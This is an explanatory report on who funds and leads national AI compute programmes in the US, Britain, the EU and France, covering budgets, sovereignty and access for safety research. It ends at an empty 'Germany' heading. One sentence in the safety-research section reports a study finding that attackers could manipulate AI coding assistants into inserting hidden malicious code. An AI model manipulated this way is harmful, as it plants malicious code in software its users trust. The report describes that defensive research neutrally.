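# Who runs state-funded national AI compute programmes

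## What is a national AI compute programme, and who counts as its leader?

A national AI compute programme is a government scheme that fully or partly funds computing power for artificial intelligence and opens it to researchers, start-ups or public bodies. Governments have bought supercomputers for decades, mostly for weather forecasting, physics and defence. Buying them for AI is newer, and the number of schemes has grown quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects across 67 countries by mid-2026. Of the projects started in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure, meaning data centres, supercomputers or schemes that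 give people time on them.

### Chips, hours and exaflops

AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, that train AI models and run them for users. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of this work. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at the same time. AI models need similar arithmetic, so GPUs handle it far faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer.

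Agencies mostly allocate and price compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used more than 10 million GPU-hours on public machines to train Apertus, an open language model, according to Christoph's *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (2026). A new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one, so GPU-hours from different programmes can't simply be added together. Analysts instead convert compute into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for instance, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s.

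Whole machines are measured by speed. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. According to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), Britain's public AI machines run at 21 "AI exaflops", and a billion people each doing one sum a second on a calculator would need about 665 years to match one second of their work. AI exaflops count calculations on short, imprecise numbers, which chips do much faster than calculations on long, precise ones. Short numbers are precise enough for AI models but not for many physics simulations. A machine's count in AI exaflops is therefore much higher than its figure in a traditional supercomputer ranking.

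### Who owns the chips, and why states buy some

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes publicly owned compute as well as compute owned by Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and some AI developers. Epoch AI counts chips by owner rather than user, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's.

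The best estimate of the public share itself is a little older and comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They gathered data on about 500 machines and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but state laboratories tend to announce their machines, while companies often don't disclose theirs, so the true public share is probably lower. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for public ones.

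States fund compute for competing reasons. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, found that policymakers worried about falling behind other countries and about relying on foreign suppliers for sensitive public work. It also found that universities and small firms cannot afford the market price, so some research never happens. Davies and Vipra name AI safety as a field that may lack compute because it does not fit commercial priorities. Researchers who cannot get compute also tend to leave for industry, which leaves fewer people outside the companies who can check the companies' work.

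National AI compute programmes do not need to match private spending, and few could try. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The British roadmap committed up to £2 billion of public money between 2025 and 2030, and cited £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres in the previous twelve months.

### Three ways to supply compute

The oldest method is for the state to own computers and allocate time on them. A ministry or research agency pays for the computer, a university or national laboratory houses it, and users apply for hours, which academics usually get free. Britain's AI Research Resource works this way, and the American NAIRR pilot pools public machines with contributions from companies. Ownership gives the state the most control over who uses the machines, but it also means choosing hardware years ahead. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer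 entirely from general-purpose processors, and some of the people Davies and Vipra spoke to now consider that a mistake, because such chips suit AI poorly.

A state can instead subsidise hours on private machines. It approves suppliers, decides which users qualify, and pays part of their bill. India's programme does this, and several Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut start-ups' costs by 40–50%. Officials then don't have to predict which chips will be needed in five years. But the state owns none of the hardware, and much of the money may go to the large cloud firms whose dominance prompted the policy.

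The remaining method is to back a company or a large data-centre campus with equity, loans, land or cheap power, as with the EU's planned AI Gigafactories and the Gulf's state-backed companies. The sums can be far larger because private investors also contribute. Researchers' share of the capacity depends on the terms the government wrote into the deal.

Davies and Vipra classified public provision somewhat differently, into general-purpose supercomputers, machines specifically for AI, networks of small local facilities, and market subsidies. They drew on desk research, interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts on Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States, and two roundtables with academics and civil society groups. Their classification dates from February 2025, before most state-backed campuses, and has no separate category for them.

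Their findings are less positive than ministers' speeches. Academic researchers remain the main users almost everywhere, even where a programme aims at start-ups or public services, and the hours may go to people who already know how to apply for them. Most researchers and start-ups want a small cluster of GPUs for development work and help with software, but press coverage and a good deal of money go to very large installations.

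Davies and Vipra's main criticism is that the public pays for the chips while private firms keep the profits, either as suppliers or as users who commercialise the results. They call this value capture. Few programmes ask for equity or a share of profits in return. A government that announces it will buy hardware specifically for AI also limits its choice of sellers and weakens its bargaining position. They add that stop-start funding deters partners, and that new data centres use electricity and water that others need. Their evidence comes from documents and interviews rather than usage records, and several interviewees worked on the programmes under discussion, including at the US National Science Foundation and the EU's supercomputing body. The claim about modest needs in particular would be worth testing against usage logs. The value-capture concern needs less testing because it is already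 clear that few companies sell the chips.

### Sponsor, official, operator

The leader of a compute programme can mean its political sponsor, its programme official or the director of its operator. The political sponsor is the minister, commissioner or head of government who sets the programme's aims and wins its budget, and is probably the person a newspaper would name as leader. The programme official is the civil servant or agency head who manages the money and writes the rules on who may apply, how applications are judged and what users must publish. The operator is the university, laboratory or company that builds the machines and runs them day to day. Its director, whom a researcher waiting for GPU-hours would name as leader, decides things like scheduling, maintenance and user support.

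These roles can be spread widely, as in 1HealthAI, a planned $97.1 million machine for health research in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public version of the index, lists Spain's science ministry, the EU's supercomputing body and the Galician regional government as lead sponsors. A Galician supercomputing centre will run the machine. CNAS quotes a minister, Óscar López, on the project, but he heads the digital transformation ministry, not the science ministry.

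The balance of power between the roles depends on how the state supplies compute. Where the state owns the machine, the programme official has real power, because the access rules govern every hour of use. Under a subsidy, there may be a dozen operators, who answer to the state for little beyond delivering the hours. With a state-backed campus, the operator is usually a company with its own customers, and the official's influence largely ends when the contract is signed.

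Safety research access is public compute that a programme reserves or prioritises for research on making AI systems safe, or for a government AI safety institute. It is a good test of who decides what. A reserved share is the strong form and usually needs a sponsor's backing. The UK government, for example, promised dedicated compute to its AI Security Institute in the roadmap, which the minister signed. Priority in a competitive call is weaker, and an official can add or drop it from one round to the next. Safety researchers who can only apply alongside everyone else have no special access.

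### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Many of these programmes call themselves sovereign, which can refer to where the machines are, who owns them, who operates them, or who supplies the chips. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish territory, the owner's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) covers operation, distinguishing legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see and control what running systems do. A state can have legal sovereignty over a data centre but lack operational sovereignty if only a foreign contractor knows how to run it.

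Location is the easiest kind of sovereignty to obtain, but it guarantees the least. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. They could not identify an operator for about half the projects, so the American share may be higher. The operator's nationality matters legally because the US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law places comparable duties on Chinese firms abroad (Huynh, 2026, *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*).

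Independence in chip supply is the hardest kind to achieve, and almost no country has it. CNAS finds Nvidia GPUs in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks, and concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence on American technology from one layer to another without ending it.

The CNAS index lists both Adastra2 and the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud as sovereign AI projects, although they are run differently. Adastra2 is a small French machine in Montpellier. A French public body owns it and a French public centre runs it, but its chips come from the American firm AMD. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud keeps government data inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it, using Nvidia chips.

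The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed in June 2026, would grade cloud services for public buyers on four levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists them as infrastructure inside the EU; demonstrated independence from other countries; EU ownership, control and staffing; and full control of the supply chain. Huynh's account of Malaysia suggests that more control is not always better. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, which exposes it to American and Chinese law but also means that neither power can cut it off entirely.

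### Reading a budget

A headline figure may include money that nobody has spent, so that is the first thing to check. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) classifies projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced projects may never go ahead. Its country totals still combine all four stages because its source documents do. A figure given as "up to" an amount, such as Britain's "up to £2 billion", is a maximum.

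A programme's headline total can include private money. The NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in contributions from companies, so a headline of $110 million would be nearly three-quarters private. A total can also cover more than computing infrastructure. The University of Cape Town's new AI computing project is part of a £58 million research partnership, but its own infrastructure grant is about $4.2 million. The Abu Dhabi cloud's budget may also cover more than the machine. CNAS gives its budget as $3.54 billion and its size as more than 4,000 GPUs, which works out at up to $885,000 a chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, the xAI machine that led the world in March 2025, cost about $35,000 a chip. Newer chips cost more, but not 25 times more, so most of the Abu Dhabi budget must be for other things.

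Capital costs also need to be separated from running costs. Suppose a government wants 1,000 GPUs for a year, which is 8.76 million GPU-hours, a little less than Apertus needed. Renting them at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would cost $17.5 million, all of it running cost. Buying the same number of chips at Colossus prices would take about $35 million of capital up front. The government would still have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs, but the machine would last several years. If it stood idle a fifth of the time, it would deliver only 7 million GPU-hours a year. A government that subsidised 40% of the rental bill would spend $7 million and could still announce all 8.76 million GPU-hours.

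## Who has run the American and British programmes?

The American and British programmes both give researchers time on shared machines, and both began with a costed public plan that soon ran into funding problems. The American plan had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion, but has so far led only to a pilot and a $35 million coordinating centre. Britain cancelled £1.3 billion of planned spending in 2024, then promised a larger sum the following year.

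### The NAIRR Task Force, 2021–2023

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American scheme for giving academics AI compute. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields outside medicine, to set up a task force to plan the NAIRR. NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the task force in June 2021 and each supplied a co-chair.

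The task force's first co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the White House office and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF. By February 2022 Manish Parashar had replaced Gianchandani, and the NAIRR Task Force (2022) agenda for that month lists Parker and Parashar as leading the sessions. Parashar also ran NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds shared computers, networks and data systems for researchers. Parker left government later that year. By the time the task force approved its final report in January 2023, she had been replaced by Tess deBlanc-Knowles, whom Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) quotes as co-chair.

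The NAIRR task force's 12 members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Andrew Moore of Google. They also included Michael Norman, who had directed the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Five years later, those two centres won the award to operate NAIRR. Few American universities run computers on that scale and NSF held an open competition, which makes favouritism less likely.

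The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart, so that old hardware could be retired on schedule. An independent operator would need another $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year. The operator would run the portal and coordinate the universities, laboratories and companies that supplied the machines, most of which it would not own. An office inside one federal agency would hold the money and oversee the work.

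### The pilot and Katie Antypas

The Task Force had also suggested a pilot that could start before the full budget arrived, and NSF launched one in January 2024. Katie Antypas led it as director of the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. She had come to NSF from the Department of Energy's computing centre at Berkeley, on an appointment that Berkeley Lab described as short-term. The pilot's budget relied heavily on in-kind contributions from companies.

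The pilot grew steadily. When NSF advertised for an operator in September 2025, it counted more than 400 research teams, 14 federal agencies and 28 private and nonprofit partners. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists more than 600 teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects. The San Diego centre's figure is higher, at about 900, possibly because it includes educators as well as research teams.

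It is unclear who heads the office now. In slides from January 2026, Apon, an NSF programme officer, told researchers that Ed Walker would become "the federal staff head" of the office (*Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, 2026). A few months later, an NSF newsletter thanked Antypas, who it said "leads the NSF Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and the NAIRR efforts". Both may be right. NSF has long borrowed senior staff from universities and laboratories, but after a reorganisation it stopped letting them supervise federal employees, a spokesperson told the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Most likely, Walker manages the office's staff and Antypas leads NAIRR, though NSF may have changed this arrangement again since the spring.

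The office's 2025 funding was $249 million, according to Apon's slides, which is modest by the standards of AI spending. It was spread over about 380 awards for everything from campus networks to software. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* finds that demand and hardware costs are growing faster than public investment, and urges NSF to give computing infrastructure a higher place within the agency.

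### The Operations Center

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF is now making it permanent, and announced the NAIRR Operations Center on 1 September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with its Texas counterpart, was awarded $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego centre, also directs the new one. Ashley Atkins is his deputy, and Maytal Dahan, in Texas, is one of three other co-leaders.

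Würthwein's team will build a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award pays for those services, so the amount of compute available still depends on what federal agencies and companies contribute. The award averages $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the minimum the Task Force thought an operator would need. According to Apon's slides, the scope could grow if the centre performs well and money is available. The gap in the hardware budget is larger, because the award includes nothing to replace the $750 million rounds.

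### NSF without a confirmed director

NSF has had no permanent director throughout this period. Sethuraman Panchanathan, who signed the Task Force's report as NSF director, resigned on 24 April 2025, during the agency's grant cuts and before his six-year term ended. NSF told MeriTalk that Brian Stone, its chief of staff, would perform the director's duties until the White House found a replacement. Stone was still doing so in November 2026.

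President Trump chose Jim O'Neill to direct the NSF. O'Neill was an investor and former deputy health secretary who had also been acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He would have been the first NSF director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. The White House sent the formal nomination on 2 March 2026, according to McKenzie, Zhang and Taylor (2026), in *FYI science policy news*. The nomination then stayed in the Senate health committee for months. When the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, scheduled a vote for 18 November, two Democratic senators objected that O'Neill had not had a public hearing, as FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* (2026) reports.

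Knott's *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director* (2026) reports that the committee called off the vote on O'Neill's nomination that day, after Cassidy said he would not support O'Neill because he "did not do enough to stand up for science" at the disease-control agency. SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026) gives the same account. Confusion about whether the committee voted seems to come from the word "rejected", which the health news site STAT used and Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) repeated, despite its own headline. The word fairly describes the effect, but no senator cast a vote.

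Zhang (2026), in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*, reports that Stone too will retire at the end of 2026, and that NSF's leaders will work with the White House to find another acting director if the Senate has not confirmed a director by 1 January. The vacancy has not stopped NAIRR, since NSF advertised and awarded the Operations Center under Stone. It probably matters more for the next step, asking Congress for the hardware money, because an acting director who is about to leave is poorly placed to do that and the White House already has its own AI science programme.

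### The Department of Energy: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy owns the largest American public supercomputers, at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne. In 2024, under Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, it proposed a programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would have combined new machines, scientific data, AI models and work on their safety. A Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

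The Trump administration took up much of the same idea in the Genesis Mission, which the president launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is responsible for building the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that connects researchers with computers, data and AI tools. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM Research, leads the work. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, is above him and presents Genesis as a White House programme. In the last section's terms, Kratsios is the sponsor and Gil is the official, but Gil has far more say over machines than most officials because his department owns them.

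In July 2026 Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion" for Genesis, a total that covers more than compute. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the commitments come from more than 15 agencies and include research awards, funding calls, datasets and access to facilities. The announcement reports a total of 278 selected projects and describes research challenges from paediatric cancer to nuclear forensics, but does not give separate figures for compute and research. Much of the computing power it describes is in machines the department already has.

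Other announcements are clearer about hardware. In October 2025, a month before the order, the department and the chip company AMD announced two machines, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge. Their combined cost of about $1 billion is for compute, but it includes private as well as public money. A package of more than $320 million in December 2025 was only partly for compute, since it funded a shared science cloud alongside awards for AI models and laboratory automation. Adding these sums to the $5 billion could count some of the money twice.

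### Britain: a promise, a cancellation and a plan

Britain's AI Research Resource began under Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science and technology secretary from February 2023 to July 2024. In the March 2023 budget, the government set aside about £900 million for the resource and an exascale computer. That November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it raised the resource's funding from £100 million to £300 million. Most of this, £225 million, went to Isambard-AI, a machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips at the University of Bristol. A smaller machine, Dawn, went to Cambridge. The government had already chosen Edinburgh for the exascale computer.

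Labour won the election in July 2024, and within a month the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, had shelved £800 million for the Edinburgh computer and another £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The government said its predecessor had announced the projects without funding them. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for the computer. Isambard-AI survived because its money was already committed.

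Kyle had meanwhile asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. It proposed expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and appointing programme directors with the autonomy to choose which research got large blocks of computing time. This approach was closer to venture investing than to academic peer review. Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities but left the role within the year.

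The government restored funding in June 2025, when its spending review promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. The Compute Roadmap, published in July, expressed the twentyfold target as a rise from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. The roadmap's "up to £2 billion" covered both the Edinburgh machine and more than £1 billion for expanding the AI Research Resource. Not all of the £750 million is AI spending, because the Edinburgh computer will also serve physicists, climate modellers and engineers.

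The people who run the machines have changed much less than the ministers. At Bristol, Simon McIntosh-Smith led the Isambard-AI project and directs the university's supercomputing centre. Sadaf Alam, who previously worked at the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has led the project's technology work. Paul Calleja, Cambridge's director of research computing, led the work on Dawn. Cambridge has since added a second AI machine, Zenith. In government, Emma Hindley is the programme official.

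### The July 2026 reorganisation

Kyle moved to another department in September 2025 and Liz Kendall replaced him. Kanishka Narayan joined Kendall's department at the same time, as a junior minister for AI. In July 2026 the government abolished the department, and Narayan entered the cabinet as AI minister under a new structure.

The case for the change is that AI now has its own minister in the cabinet. A junior minister has to persuade a secretary of state before anyone argues with the Treasury, and ministers looking for savings can quickly cut a compute budget, as they did in 2024. Narayan also already knew the programme, so it does not have another newcomer in charge.

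One argument against splitting the department is that public supercomputers serve science as much as AI. The old department was responsible for research funding, university computing and AI policy, so one secretary of state could settle a dispute over who should get computing time at Edinburgh. A split also takes up officials' time for months, and the roadmap's target is only four years away. Universities need to order chips well in advance, so a settled budget would probably help them more than a seat in the cabinet.

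### Compute for safety research

Both governments promised early on that safety research would benefit. When it launched the pilot, NSF said it would "initially support AI research to advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI", alongside applications in health and the environment. That is priority in the weak sense, since it reserved no hours. (The part of the pilot called NAIRR Secure is something else, a set of protected systems for sensitive data such as medical records.)

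Some of that research has happened. NSF's two-year review describes five projects, two of which bear on safety. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models, using a public cluster in Illinois. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found them vulnerable. Apon's slides also mention a University of Rochester project on detecting faked audio and video. The review doesn't give the share of the more than 600 teams that worked on safety, and we can't infer it from five showcase projects. However, the grants NSF terminated from April 2025 included work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive.

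Somewhat surprisingly, NAIRR kept trustworthy AI as a goal after the change of president. "Advance trustworthy AI" was one of the Task Force's four goals in 2023, and Bruch lists "AI interpretability, security and trust" among NAIRR's four goals in 2026. The goal of increasing the diversity of talent was replaced by training the AI workforce. By contrast, FASST had made safe and trustworthy models one of its main parts, but none of the 18 Genesis challenges that the White House announced in July is about making AI systems themselves safer.

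Britain promised more in November 2023, when it gave priority on the AI Research Resource to the government team that became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. For the first 20 months, the team had priority on little compute, only Dawn and a first phase of Isambard-AI with 168 chips. The full Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, the same month the government promised the institute dedicated compute in the roadmap, and the institute now uses the machine. The British government's safety team therefore has a claim on a large public machine that outside academics lack, while American safety researchers still have to apply to NAIRR alongside everyone else.

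## Who runs the programmes of the European Union, France, Germany and Canada?

The European Union buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a Luxembourg-based body with 39 member countries. National computing centres run the machines. France and Germany host the two largest and also have their own programmes. Canada has a seat on EuroHPC's board, but its main effort is a separate strategy worth up to C$2 billion.

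### EuroHPC's director, its board and the Commission

Anders Dam Jensen has been EuroHPC's executive director since September 2020. He previously ran IT at the air-freight company Cargolux and then at NATO, according to EuroHPC JU's *Anders Dam Jensen*. EuroHPC dates from 2018 but gained control of its own budget only when he arrived, according to ETP4HPC's *The EuroHPC JU is now running under its own steam* (2020). Under the statutes on EUR-Lex, a director serves a four-year term, which the board can extend once by up to four years, so Jensen would have to leave by September 2028.

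Jensen is the programme official. He signs the contracts, spends the budget and monitors how EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of computing time. However, he has no vote on the governing board, which decides what to buy and who may use it.

The board has one representative from each country and one from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission holds half the votes and must cast them as a block. A plan to buy new machines needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of EU member states, representing 65% of their population. The Commission also draws up the shortlist for director, and the board can dismiss a director only if the Commission proposes it.

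The rules change when EuroHPC picks the supplier of a particular machine. The countries' half of the votes is then divided according to what each has contributed, and 75% of all votes must be in favour. A country that supplies more than half of the national money can block the contract. (These are the 2021 rules, which the EU has since amended.)

The board's chair is Rafał Duczmal, a physicist by training who represented Poland in several European research bodies. The board elected him in October 2023 to succeed Herbert Zeisel, according to EuroHPC JU (2023), and later gave him a second two-year term. The statutes allow only one extension, so he should step down in 2027. His vice-chair, Thomas Skordas, probably has more influence in a dispute, because the statutes reserve that post for the Commission's representative. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists the programme official Emma Hindley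 as Britain's member.

### The AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC gained the power to set them up in June 2024 and chose 19 in three rounds: seven in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025. The last round included 1HealthAI, the Galician health machine. In October 2025 EuroHPC also chose 13 AI Factory Antennas, national support centres with remote access to a partner factory's computer.

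The factories and antennas have mobilised €2.6 billion, according to EUSPA's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a set of slides on the programme. The slides put total investment in EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI Factories at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. According to the slides, the programme will add 15 new machines and carry out one major upgrade, which would increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

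Start-ups and other small companies get priority at the factories, through three access routes of their own. Scientists can apply for AI projects through a separate route, which offers a fixed allocation for 12 months after a peer review of about a month. None of the routes on the slides is for safety research. A safety team can apply as an ordinary AI project, but it has no special claim like the one Britain gives its AI Security Institute. Jensen couldn't grant one himself, because the board sets the access conditions for the EU's share of the machines.

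### From InvestAI to a tender

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, is the political sponsor of the next stage. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she announced InvestAI, which was to mobilise €20 billion for up to five AI Gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. A gigafactory is a much larger site that companies would build and run with public support. The Commission reasoned that even the best AI Factories, with up to 25,000 advanced chips, could develop only "middle-range AI models".

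Her announcement came before most of the analysis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) states that changing the law is the only way to fulfil her commitment, and that the Commission carried out no impact assessment. The Commission did consult governments, companies and banks, and an informal call drew 77 proposals. Most came from organisations that hoped to build or host a site, so they are weak evidence that Europe has enough users for one.

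Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has advanced the plan. In ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* she calls computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". The regulation that added gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate came into force on 20 January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The tender followed on 30 July, several months later than planned, and by then the maximum number of sites had risen from five to seven.

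EuroHPC's governing board will choose the winners, with advice from independent experts and a financial institution. In answers to questions before the tender, EuroHPC said that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, although they sit on the board that approves the result. Excluding them is meant to prevent a government from steering public money to a favoured company.

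### Who would pay the €30 billion?

The Commission advertises the gigafactories as a €30 billion investment. Up to €10 billion of that is public money and at least €20 billion is private money that it hopes to attract. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the maximum EU contribution per site. The tender has two lots, one for up to four smaller sites and another for up to three larger ones. Multiplying the maximum by the number of sites gives these totals:

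| Source of money | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, four smaller sites | €0.4 billion | €1.6 billion | €2 billion |
| EU, three larger sites | €0.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €3 billion |
| Matching money from member states | €1 billion | €4 billion | €5 billion |
| Private investors (expected) | not split | not split | at least €20 billion |

Only the first phase falls under the current EU budget, which ends in 2027. The EU's €4 billion for the second phase depends on the next budget, which governments haven't yet adopted (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Member states have to match the EU's money, so most of their contribution probably depends on that budget too. That leaves about €2 billion of public money, a fifteenth of the headline figure, that doesn't depend on it.

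The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the companies must raise the money to build it. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The promise gives the companies a guaranteed customer, which they can show to a bank. The public authorities get a fixed share of the hours, which they could use for researchers or hospitals, but they commit to buying those hours before anyone knows what they will be worth.

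The sites would be very large compared with other public computing sites. Each smaller site must have at least 25,000 advanced chips in the first phase and 75,000 in the second, while each larger one needs 40,000 and then 100,000. Even in its first phase, a smaller site would have more than four times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI.

### The moving deadline

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, after no bids had arrived, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by October isn't strong evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days before a deadline.

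On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline again, but only for the smaller sites. Those bids are now due on 4 February 2027, while the deadline for the larger sites passed on 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). France, Poland, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Finland are seeking smaller sites, while Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are seeking larger ones.

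EuroHPC said it wanted to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. So even some of the €2 billion that looked safest was still uncertain in November. Under the tender, decisions were planned for early 2027 and sites were to open within 18 months of signing. The early 2027 date now looks hard to meet for the smaller sites.

### How European must a gigafactory be?

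In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, warned that the timetable would be hard for countries that had already adopted their budgets. Its main objection, however, was to the large American cloud companies. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the Forum asks EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud provider has a dominant or controlling position. It also asks that European users get priority and that any capacity going to others require prior approval.

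The Commission lets consortia buy hardware from Europe or from "like-minded countries". It has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make supply easier, according to Eunews (2026). The Commission's position is compatible with the Forum's letter, because the letter is about who controls and uses the sites, and the hardware rule is about who makes the chips. The Commission has little choice about where the chips come from. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100%.

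The disagreement is sharper over customers. The January regulation lets EuroHPC exclude foreign companies from a consortium on security grounds. But the tender lets global cloud companies become anchor customers, meaning large early buyers that make a site financially viable, and Open Future notes that the services they run there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. A European consortium could therefore own a gigafactory and rent much of it to the companies that the Forum wants to keep out. Although the tender requires a plan to broaden the customer base over time, the Forum seems to have the better argument, because an operator that needs American customers to pay its debts will find it hard to turn them away.

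### France

GENCI, a company owned by the French state, research bodies and universities, buys France's public supercomputers. Philippe Lavocat was its chief executive in 2023, when EuroHPC chose France to host its second exascale machine. Jean Zay, France's best-known public AI machine, is at IDRIS, a computing centre near Paris that belongs to the national research organisation CNRS. Pierre-François Lavallée directed IDRIS in 2024, when the centre added 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips to Jean Zay.

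At the end of 2025, Philippe Baptiste was France's minister for research and Anne Le Hénanff was its junior minister for AI. Laurent Crouzet represents the country on the EuroHPC board.

The second exascale machine is Alice Recoque. EuroHPC has signed the contract for it with the French company Eviden, and the atomic energy agency CEA will host it south of Paris. In July 2026 EuroHPC counted it among the supercomputers it had "already deployed", but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as its arrival date. France also wants a gigafactory, and has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from any French site EuroHPC selects. Public bodies, including research organisations and hospitals, would use this capacity.

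Researchers can use Jean Zay for free if they publish their results. Safety researchers can apply on the same terms, which suit academic work better than a company's confidential tests of its own models.

### Germany

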